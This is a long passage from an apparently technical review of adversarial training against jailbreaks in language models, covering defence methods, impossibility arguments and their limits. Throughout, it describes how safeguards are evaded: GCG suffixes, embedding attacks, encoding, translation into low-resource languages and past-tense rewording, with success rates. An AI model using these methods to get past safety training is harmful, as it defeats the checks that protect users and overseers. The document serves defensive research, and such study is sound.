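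In tests by Zou and colleagues on Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten conditions, including a plain request with no attack. The MT-Bench score hardly changed, from 8.05 to 8.00. On Mistral-7B, the average success rate was 9.8% with circuit breakers and 31.7% with R2D2, although R2D2 did better against GCG, the attack it had trained on (7.8% compared with 11.2%). Circuit breakers learn from examples which internal states count as harmful, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the method's quality depends heavily on how well those examples bring out the intended states. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100% success rate with a modified attack on the embeddings.

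### Combining rewritten prompts with embedding attacks

Continuous training explores a small region around each request, and a thorough rewrite can land far outside it. Training on collected paraphrases covers distant points but not the space around them. Dékány and colleagues combined the two in MixAT, whose perturbation set is

S = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }.

In about half of the training batches, the program first replaces the harmful requests with persuasive paraphrases, then runs the continuous search around the paraphrases' embeddings. In the other half, it searches around the original requests' embeddings. The loss combines the usual away, toward and utility terms.

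They counted a request as broken if any of their attacks succeeded on it, which reflects the threat from a determined attacker better than an average success rate does. The table shows their results for Zephyr-7B. All figures except the cost are percentages, and the "harmless" column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered. Latent training appears twice because they tried two versions, one that preserves ordinary behaviour with a KL penalty and one that uses fine-tuning on ordinary conversations instead.

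| Training | GCG | PAIR | Paraphrases | Any attack | Harmless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 97.5 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 | – |
| Collected paraphrases | 55.0 | 15.0 | 2.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 | $9 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 | $192 |
| Continuous | 12.5 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 | $20 |
| Latent, KL penalty | 45.0 | 85.0 | 62.5 | 97.5 | 93.2 | $8 |
| Latent, fine-tuning | 20.0 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 | $8 |
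| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 | $11 |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 | $80 |

R2D2 and the model trained on paraphrases have the same score in the "any attack" column for opposite reasons. R2D2 stopped every GCG attack but failed against paraphrases, while the other model failed against GCG. MixAT did well against both, and against PAIR, which was not used in its training. With only 40 requests, 15% is six requests, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 29%. Tests on a larger set of requests mostly showed the same pattern.

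MixAT also seems to lead to fewer refusals of harmless requests than most rival methods, but this did not hold for other models. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous before MixAT training and 40% afterwards, and Qwen2.5-32B went from 98.8% to 47.2%. With such a large shift in what the models refuse, some of their robustness must come from refusing more of everything.

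Dékány and colleagues also tested whether the attack has to be rerun during training, by generating all the attacks against the original model and training on that fixed set. The share of requests broken by at least one attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr (MixAT's figure is slightly lower in their text than in the table) and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B. Both versions used the same kind of attacks, so the difference comes from aiming them at the current weights. Among these studies, this result most clearly supports the strict definition of adversarial training.

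### What developers report about their own models

The largest of these research models has 32 billion parameters, and the researchers could publish every setting. Companies with closed models give less specific accounts. OpenAI describes training red-teaming models for internal use, including one called GPT-Red. These models look for weaknesses before a release and also generate attacks while other models are being trained. OpenAI says people work too slowly to produce attacks in the number and variety that training needs. If the attacks respond to the current state of the model being trained, this is adversarial training in the strict sense, with a trained attacker doing the inner maximisation. Such an attacker writes actual prompts, which avoids the gap between embeddings and text, but it finds only the attacks it has learned to write.

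OpenAI credits "new robustness safety training techniques" with making GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions. The phrase could cover any of the methods above. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got past the refusal fell from 41% to 8.5%. That is a large improvement if the tests were equally hard for both models, but OpenAI chose the tests itself, and a refusal rate on jailbreaks doesn't measure how many legitimate security questions the model now declines.

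OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This lets a developer choose a stricter trade-off between robustness and over-refusal for some accounts, if it can identify them, whereas academic methods use the same trade-off for everyone. To check the training, OpenAI reran jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods and then had its latest automated attackers search for new ones. The new searches are more informative because the reruns are a static test, which a model can pass by having learned those particular attacks.

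## The view that no finite training can close every gap

When OpenAI uses automated attackers to search a new model for jailbreaks and finds few, the result covers only the attacks it tried. Pessimists about adversarial training start from this limit and hold that some input will always make a model fail, however long developers train it and however many attacks they include. Their arguments come from logic, probability, geometry, cryptography and the statistics of images. These arguments are independent of one another and vary greatly in how much they prove.

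### Gödel's theorem and jailbreaks

The broadest argument is a proof by Vassilev (2025), a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. Vassilev concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. He counts safety training as a guardrail, along with filters and monitoring, so the conclusion would cover adversarial training too.

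In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that no finite set of mathematical rules is enough to derive every true mathematical statement. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the length of computer programs. The proof imagines a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. It runs like this:

1. The prompts that a policy forbids are infinite in number, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless text.
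2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A simple program could then go through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepted a pair, and output that prompt.
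4. This search program has to contain the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits, plus a fixed set of instructions. If n is a million and the instructions take 10,000 bits, the program has about 10,020 bits. It outputs a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even where it is true.

Vassilev infers from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but the inference does not follow. The truth that the checker misses concerns the length of the programs that output a prompt. A guardrail does not have to determine that length, only whether the prompt is forbidden. The search in step 3 even relies on a program that can list the forbidden prompts, which is most of what a guardrail has to do.

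A filter that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" can't verify statements about program length either, so the theorem applies to it in full, yet it enforces its own rule perfectly. Attackers can still ask about bombs without using the word, but they succeed because the rule poorly describes what the developer wanted to block, not because of Gödel's theorem.

Vassilev also makes a more persuasive, informal argument. Guardrails have to interpret language, and language is ambiguous. A request to show how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If the rules are finite and the ways of phrasing a request are effectively unlimited, some phrasings will probably fall outside the rules. This is plausible and fits the experience of developers whose models learned to resist one kind of rewriting but failed against another.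 But it generalises from experience, and a model that learned what requests have in common, instead of a list of phrasings, could be a counterexample.

Real models accept prompts of limited length, so Vassilev adds a version of the theorem for a finite set of prompts, but it has the same weakness. His point that nobody could test every string that fits into a modern model is stronger. He also notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works. In NIST's announcement, he recommends constant searching and patching to make attacks too expensive.

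### Policies that no program can enforce perfectly

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a sounder argument. They consider a guard, a program that inspects each of a model's outputs and either passes or blocks it. If the model can produce any finite text, an error-free guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can determine in finite time whether the policy forbids any given text.

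Many reasonable policies are undecidable. Suppose a model writes computer programs, and the policy forbids any program that would ever erase the user's files. For any program M, someone can write a new program that first runs M, with no outside effects, and then erases the files if M finishes. The new program violates the policy exactly when M finishes, so a perfect guard could determine whether any program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this, so no perfect guard exists for this policy. This is true of every guard design, including language models, regardless of training.

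For such a policy, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs, and a guard that stops everything harmful must also block infinitely many harmless outputs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches nearly the same result for guardrails placed between an AI agent and the computer it controls. It adds that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many.

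The proof by Amer and his co-authors does not rule out every perfect guard. A list of banned phrases is decidable, so a perfect guard for it exists. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists for any policy, because the forbidden outputs form a finite list. However, no general method can produce these lists for an undecidable policy. Most jailbreaks seek text for a human reader, but the proof extends to readers only if they carry out any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. Amer and his co-authors say that this is not a theorem about persuasion.

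A guard can make infinitely many errors and still err rarely. For any tolerance above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and has a probability below that tolerance of wrongly blocking a permitted one. This is possible because nearly all the probability belongs to a finite set of texts, so the guard can classify those correctly and block everything else. The theorem therefore allows a guard to work almost all the time in ordinary use.

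An attacker, however, chooses texts deliberately rather than at random. Amer and colleagues show that if a share α of uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability σ and then do harm of at least λ, the expected harm per use is at least ασλ, whatever the error rate in ordinary use. This bound also applies to decidable policies, so it does not depend on Turing's undecidability result. The size of σ has to be measured, since no theorem about decidability can determine it.

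### Drawing out unlikely behaviour with longer prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it, an attacker can bring it back with a prompt of predictable length.

They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

P₋ is an ill-behaved source, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before the model has read any prompt. Once the model reads a prompt s, the weights change by Bayes' rule. The odds of the ill-behaved source become

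α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

A prompt that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊ therefore shifts the model towards bad behaviour. The theorem has two main conditions. P₋ has to go on behaving badly whatever text comes before it. And its text has to remain distinguishable from that of P₊, so that each further sentence from P₋ adds more than a fixed amount β to the logarithm of the odds, on average. Under these conditions, some prompt of

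(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences brings the model's behaviour score to within ε of the worst that the theorem guarantees for P₋. The score runs from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good.

Suppose log 1/α is 20, so the odds of bad behaviour start at about one in 485 million, and β is 5. Both values are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. Each sentence multiplies the odds by e⁵, or 148. They rise to about one in 3.3 million after one sentence, one in 22,000 after two, and one in 148 after three. After four they are even, and after five they are 148 to one in favour. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 4.7 sentences. An attacker who only repeated a plain request until the ill-behaved source turned up would need hundreds of millions of attempts.

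Further training helps little in this model. Making α a thousand times smaller adds log 1,000, or 6.9, to the sum and lengthens the prompt by only 1.4 sentences. Other defences also only lengthen the prompt. If the developer samples 100 answers and releases the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about one more sentence. If the developer places a fixed instruction to behave well before every prompt, the length of the attack must grow in proportion to the length of the instruction. In a conversation, the language model's well-behaved replies force the attacker to write more in total.

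Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody knows how to separate a real model into two sources, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used it in place of P₋. They then gave the original model increasingly long texts from this copy. The original model's behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to what their fitted values of α and β predicted. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

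They also found that β was about five times as large in the chat model as in the version from before its safety training. Based on this, they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out.

The theorem applies only if the model contains a whole ill-behaved source, P₋, that stays ill-behaved and keeps sounding different from the rest of the model. A non-zero probability of a harmful answer is not enough, since a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero. Adversarial training might remove such a source. If it teaches the well-behaved part to expect hostile text and go on refusing, hostile sentences favour P₋ less, β falls, and the length of the prompt the theorem guarantees grows without limit as β approaches zero. Whether training achieves this is an open question that the theorem doesn't settle, because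 it takes β as given.

The experiments also leave room for doubt. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, and the theory scores only the next sentence, whereas a detailed answer to a dangerous technical request has to be much longer, and correct. Wolf and colleagues built their attack texts by fine-tuning a copy of the target, which requires its weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away directly. Still, the objection that a working prompt may exist but be hard to find is weaker against this argument than against Vassilev's, because Wolf and colleagues give a method for producing prompts, and those prompts worked on one real model.

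### Small error rates in high dimensions

For image classifiers, the strongest mathematical argument comes from geometry. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied an artificial task with two classes. Points of one class lie on a sphere of radius 1, and points of the other lie on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre. For the inner sphere they proved that if a classifier gets a share μ of the points wrong, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

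Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The bound holds for every classifier, wherever its errors lie.

For example, a classifier might err on 0.1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a cap, a single round patch centered on one pole. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√3,072, or 0.018, because the squares of all 3,072 coordinates add up to 1. A normal variable exceeds its average by more than 3.09 standard deviations 0.1% of the time, so the edge of the cap is 3.09/√3,072 = 0.056 above the equator. Nearly all points lie close to the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.056 from an error. Two random points are about 1.41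 apart, 25 times as far.

On an ordinary globe, the same cap would be a small spot around the pole, and a typical point would be nearly a quarter of the way round from it. The table gives the greatest possible distance from a typical point to the nearest error, measured along the surface of a sphere of radius 1.

| Share of errors | 3 dimensions | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
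| 1 in 100 | 1.37 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.51 | 0.14 | 0.056 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.57 | 0.21 | 0.086 |

In high dimensions, a large improvement in accuracy brings only a small improvement in robustness. In 3,072 dimensions, doubling the distance from 0.056 to 0.112 would require the error rate to fall from one in a thousand to about one in three billion.

Trained networks come close to the bound. Gilmer and colleagues trained one on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors among 20 million random test points. Yet a gradient search easily found misclassified points on the inner sphere, at an average distance of 0.18 from where it started. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

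The argument does not rule out robustness for a classifier that makes no errors. On this task, such a classifier is easy to write. It compares a point's distance from the centre with 1.15, and no change shorter than 0.15 can fool it. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a suitably designed network that reached a perfect solution with unlimited data. With a million training points, its error rate was far below one in a billion, but it still had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same data by another method, and notes that adversarial training of standard networks on this task becomes extremely difficult in high dimensions. The geometry therefore allows a robust solution, though standard training may not find it.

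Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, tried to close the exit by assuming more about the data. They consider images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1, and suppose that each class is spread over the cube without too much concentration. Take a label that the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. The other labels then cover at least half, and in high dimensions nearly every point is close to any region that large. A random image from the class is therefore either misclassified or within a distance ε of a misclassification, with a probability of at least

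1 − U · exp(−2πε²)/(2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class, compared with 1 for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. No classifier can escape this by being more accurate.

The strength of the guarantee depends on U. CIFAR-10 studies commonly let each value change by up to 8/255, which allows a total change of length up to 1.74. At ε = 1.74, the bound is roughly 1 − U/(2 billion). If two classes each filled half the cube, U would be 2 and practically every image would be vulnerable. But if all pictures in a class had the same 31 of their 3,072 values in the lower half of the range, the class would fit into one part in 2³¹ of the cube, U would exceed two billion, and the bound would guarantee nothing. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, which is a far stricter constraint. The limit on U is looser for bigger images and larger changes. At a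 length of 10, which Shafahi and colleagues used to illustrate attacks on a network for larger photographs, the bound remains informative until U reaches about 10²⁷⁴.

The bound is also weak for the kind of attack that most robustness studies use. If the limit applies to each value separately, the same formula with ε = 8/255 gives 1 − 5U, which is below zero. A tighter version can cover smaller changes when the classifier assigns a label to only a very small part of the cube, as it might with ImageNet's 1,000 labels. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than the number of dimensions, is the main cause of vulnerability.

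Other work has relaxed the assumption that data lie evenly on a sphere. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the sphere bound to a wider family of distributions, including normal distributions stretched in some directions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies a version of the geometry to noise. Because the experimenter chooses the noise, the argument does not depend on how photographs are distributed.

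Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph, made by adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each value. The copies are typically 5.5 away from the original, but the geometry of normal distributions implies that at least half of them are within 2.33 × 0.1, or about 0.23, of an error. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size would shift each value by about one step on the 256-level scale. Here a modest error rate in noise does imply adversarial examples on real pictures, although they lie near the noisy copies and not necessarily near the original. The argument again does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors in noise.

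People are the best evidence that such a classifier can exist, since they still recognise the cat in most of the altered pictures that fool networks. If vulnerability to small adversarial changes were unavoidable for natural images, people should be vulnerable too. The comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody can find the weak points of a person's visual system by computing gradients through it. Even so, human vision is far harder to fool with small changes than any ordinary network, so the geometry of natural images can't be what makes the networks so fragile.

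### Patterns that predict well and are easily altered

When an image fools a network but not a person, the network is probably relying on something people ignore. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued for this explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They said images contain faint patterns that really do predict the label, but a small change can erase or replace them. They called these patterns non-robust features. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

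Their best-known experiment tests whether an adversarial change contains such patterns. They gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random target label, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label, and stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. They trained a new network on this collection alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It got about 63% right, where guessing would give 10%.

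The images labelled "cat" mostly showed other things and had only the small adversarial change in common, so the new network must have learned to recognise real cats from that change. In a stricter version, Ilyas and colleagues moved every label to the next class, so that all the dogs carried the same wrong label. A network that relied on visible content would then be wrong nearly every time on ordinary photographs, but the new network got about 44% right.

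This helps explain why an attack built against one network often works on another. The two networks learn from similar data, so they pick up many of the same fragile patterns. This also suggests that adding more data of the same kind won't remove the problem, because the same patterns will predict the label in the new data.

Something similar may happen in language models. The model trained with R2D2 refused commands rather than harmful requests, relying on a pattern that predicted harm well in its training data but was easy to alter. One case does not show that refusals in general depend on such shortcuts, but it is the kind of failure to expect if the argument is right.

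However, the experiment only partly supports the pessimistic view, because it concerns networks trained for accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training changes the goal, so that a pattern is useful only if it survives the attack. Ilyas and colleagues also made a set of images that kept mainly the patterns an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on that set produced a network with some robustness. A developer who can change which patterns the model relies on does not face an impossible task, though giving up patterns that predict the label may reduce accuracy. People's ability to recognise the objects again shows that enough robust patterns exist.

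### Filters with less computing power than the model

If training leaves gaps, a developer can put a separate filter in front of the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues argue in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that a filter cannot close every gap either. Their argument assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. These cryptographic puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel.

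Under this assumption, Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that can make it produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones. The speed condition is realistic because developers want filters to use little compute. If the model and the attacker share a secret, or the attacker knows a public key belonging to the model, the result extends to any filter that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means any practical filter.

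They also consider filters that read the model's answer. They show that for every language model there exist a second model with a similar running time and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can tell them from the first model's. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They acknowledge that filtering outputs is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, so the result applies to cases where it is hard, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain customers. Instructions for a familiar weapon are much easier to filter, even if the prompt that obtained them was disguised.

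These statements are about models that somebody could build. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and the proof does not imply that a chatbot trained in the usual way resembles it. They reply that weaknesses that looked artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a fair reason not to dismiss theoretical attacks, but it gives no estimate of how many real prompts would get past a real filter.

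The theorems also assume a filter without access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that a safe system's judgment has to be part of the model itself, which is where adversarial training tries to put it. Their result is therefore an argument against relying on external filters alone, and a reason for developers to keep training the model to refuse.

The main theorem does not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues ask why anyone with such a filter would still use the untrusted model, since the filter could do its work. A developer could answer that the two have different jobs, and that a system trained only to judge prompts does not need to follow the instructions in them. The developer would still have to pay to run the filter on every request, and to train it against prompts designed to fool it.

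## The view that training has covered too few kinds of input

The impossibility proofs suggest that some failures are unavoidable, but they do not show that today's jailbreaks are among them. Many jailbreaks are simple rewordings that a person can recognize as the original request. On the optimistic view, training on more kinds of input would close many of the gaps these jailbreaks exploit.

### Refusals that reach less far than abilities

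In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced many jailbreaks to a difference in training data. A model gets its abilities from a huge and varied body of text, but learns to refuse from a much smaller and more uniform set of examples. It can therefore follow instructions in many forms that the refusal examples never covered. Wei and colleagues used the term "mismatched generalisation" for this failure of refusals to carry over to unusual requests that the model is still able to follow.

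One of their tests used a standard encoding that turns any data into a string of ordinary characters. The test included 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 answered 3% of them in plain English, but 34% when both requests and answers used the encoding. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, but it was no safer. Its responses were unclear 91% of the time, mostly because it could not read the encoding.

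For this reason, Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve the problem. A larger model learns to read more kinds of input, and refusals may be missing for any new kind. Wei and colleagues argued that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Training against one kind of attack did not help much with others. Anthropic seems to have trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. In the test, the model refused every role-play attack and also a harmless question in the same form. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks still worked.

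Wei and colleagues also described a cause that broader data might not remove, which is a conflict within the training objective. Developers train a model to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, for example with harmless-looking rules about style that leave little room for a refusal. GPT-4 answered 25% of the requests under such rules and none when the rules were reversed. Their argument applies more to the refusal training of 2023 than to later methods, because adversarial training changes the objective and rewards the model for refusing when its goals conflict in this way. Latent adversarial training, for instance, greatly reduced the success of attacks that supply the first words of an answer.

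### Translation and the past tense

Translation is a clear case of mismatched generalisation. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4's safeguards failed on less than 1% of harmful requests in English, but on 79% after a free online service translated them into languages with little text online, such as Zulu. The same service could translate the answers back into English. The attack works only if the model understands the language well enough to help. On the small open models that Nguyen and colleagues tested, translation rarely led to a usable answer.

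Even in English, putting a harmful request in the past tense can get it past a model's refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past, with up to 20 rewordings of each. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o, from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama-3 8B. On GPT-4o, a single rewording worked for 57% of the requests. A second automatic judge put GPT-4o's final figure at 65%, so the exact rate is uncertain, though it clearly rose.

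Rewording harmful requests in the past tense raised the attack success rate on R2D2, the version of Zephyr trained against GCG suffixes, from 23% to 98%. The past tense itself is probably not the main reason, because future-tense rewordings reached 94% on R2D2, but only 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both kinds of rewording turn commands into questions, and R2D2 had learned to refuse commands rather than harmful requests.

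Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They tested the model on the other 50. They also varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training data, so that refusals made up between 2% and 30% of it.

| Refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success rate | Borderline harmless requests refused |
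|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

This is good evidence for the optimistic view. The model had never seen the 50 test requests, so it must have learned something about the past tense in general. But the fix covers only one form of request, and in the run that stopped the attack, the model refused seven times as many harmless requests as before. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought more data would improve this trade-off.

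A developer can't make such a repair for every form of request, because nobody has a list of the forms. GPT-4o, for example, had become resistant to a known attack but could still be jailbroken by a change of tense. The known attack used suffixes that others had built on an older open model, and it worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to GPT-4o.

### Why robust learning needs more examples

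Training data can also contain too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, even if all the examples come from the same distribution as the test data.

Researchers studied an artificial task with two classes, in which each input is a list of d numbers. The classes are centred at θ and −θ, where θ has length √d, so its values have a typical size of 1. Each example is the centre of its class plus random noise in every value, with a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). A single labelled example x is then enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% errors. Its weights are y·x, where y is +1 or −1 depending on the class of x.

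Suppose d is 10,000, every value of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. New inputs from the positive class score 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But the weights also contain the noise from the one training example, and their absolute values add up to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each input value by up to 0.25 can lower any score by 0.25 × 40,700, or about 10,200, which is enough to change the predicted label of roughly half of the inputs. If the learner averages four examples, the noise in the weights halves, the attack lowers scores by only about 5,400, and fewer than 1% of attacked inputs get the wrong label.

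Four examples instead of one is a small price, but it grows with the number of dimensions. If the attacker may change each value by ε, a learner needs roughly

n ≈ ε²√d

examples, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy. The lower limit holds for every learning algorithm and every type of model. With noise at this level and fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust error is close to one half, and a classifier that gives every input the same label does equally well.

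Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar gap between robustness on training images and on new ones when they used real images. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. It classified about 87% of clean test images correctly.

The size of the gap depends on the data. If every input value is either 1 or −1, a classifier that first rounds each value can undo small changes and needs no more examples for robustness than for accuracy. This may be why networks that classify handwritten digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white, reach about 90% robust accuracy. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later work, also reports that the number of examples needed depends on the distribution of the data.

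Hu and colleagues cite the theorem as one reason language models trained on small sets of harmful requests stay vulnerable. The theorem covers small changes to lists of numbers, not rewording, so it applies here only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because a few hundred requests are a tiny sample of what people can write.

### Distributional adversarial training

In February 2026, Hu and colleagues proposed distributional adversarial training (DAT), the most direct attempt so far to act on this view. They point out that training can only approximate the robust risk, with two sources of error. Approximation error comes from training on a fixed set of prompts instead of all natural text, and optimisation error comes from using the worst change that a search finds near each prompt instead of the worst one that exists.

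Continuous adversarial training reduces the optimisation error but not the approximation error, because translating a harmful request or putting it in the past tense can move it outside the region the training searches.

Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between model-specific and data-specific prompts. A GCG suffix is model-specific because it exploits peculiarities of one model's weights, and it often fails on another model. A data-specific prompt would naturally come before a harmful answer in ordinary text. It tends to work on many models because they were trained on much the same text.

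DAT finds data-specific prompts by taking a harmful answer ŷ and sampling prompts x that could have led to it, from the distribution q(x | ŷ). Ordinary language models are badly suited to this because they write from left to right and model the answer given the prompt. A diffusion language model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. It can therefore keep the answer fixed and fill in a hidden prompt, a technique called inpainting. If the answer begins like a phishing email, the prompt might be a blunt command, a request for a scene in a novel or an exercise for a security course.

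The full method has four steps:

1. **Generation.** For each of 100 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters called LLaDA writes 1,000 prompts that fit the start of a harmful answer.
2. **Selection.** The program gives all of these prompts to the model that is to be trained, and an automatic judge called StrongREJECT scores the responses for harmfulness. The 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour go into the training set, 1,600 in all.
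3. **Search.** During training, the program searches around each prompt's embeddings, as in continuous adversarial training. Hu and colleagues set no limit on how far the embeddings may move. They limit only the number of search steps, to 20 for Llama3-8B and 40 for Qwen2.5-14B.
4. **Update.** The weights change so as to reverse the effect of the search, while a KL penalty keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary conversations close to the original.

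With y for the refusal and p_diff for the diffusion model, the objective to minimise is

E over ŷ and x ~ p_diff(x | ŷ) of [ max over δ in S of ( log p_θ(ŷ | x + δ) − log p_θ(y | x + δ) ) ] + λ·L_KL.

The outer average deals with the approximation error and the inner maximum with the optimisation error. L_KL is the penalty on ordinary conversations, and λ sets its weight.

### What the theorem guarantees

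Hu and colleagues also prove that training on generated prompts can stand in for training on natural ones. Let R_pop be the average worst-case loss over natural prompts that lead to harmful answers, and let R_diff be the same average over the diffusion model's prompts. Then

|R_pop − R_diff| ≤ 2Mε.

M is a limit on the size of the loss, and ε is a limit on how much the generated prompts differ from natural ones, not the size of a perturbation. For a given answer, this difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of prompts. The theorem assumes that this distance, averaged over harmful answers, is at most ε.

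The proof starts with a fixed harmful answer, for which both risks average the same loss and differ only in the probabilities of the prompts. If the generator moves a share t of the probability from some prompts to others, the average changes by at most 2Mt. This worst case occurs when the loss is M on the prompts that lose probability and −M on those that gain it. Averaging over all harmful answers then gives a difference between the two risks of at most 2Mε.

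For example, suppose the generator matches natural text perfectly except that it never produces Zulu, and 3% of natural prompts are in Zulu. Then ε is 0.03, and if M is 10, the two risks differ by at most 0.6. The trained model could still fail on every Zulu prompt, because those prompts barely affect the average, and an attacker who noticed this would write only in Zulu.

The assumptions are also hard to check. Nobody can measure ε, because that would require knowing the true probability of every possible prompt. The loss has no natural limit M because it contains logarithms of probabilities. Clipping the loss would impose a limit, but Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs used in continuous training. The theorem also compares averages over everything the generator could write, whereas the training set holds only the 16 most effective prompts out of every 1,000. The theorem explains why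 a better generator should help, but it gives no guarantee for any particular trained model.

### Results on two open models

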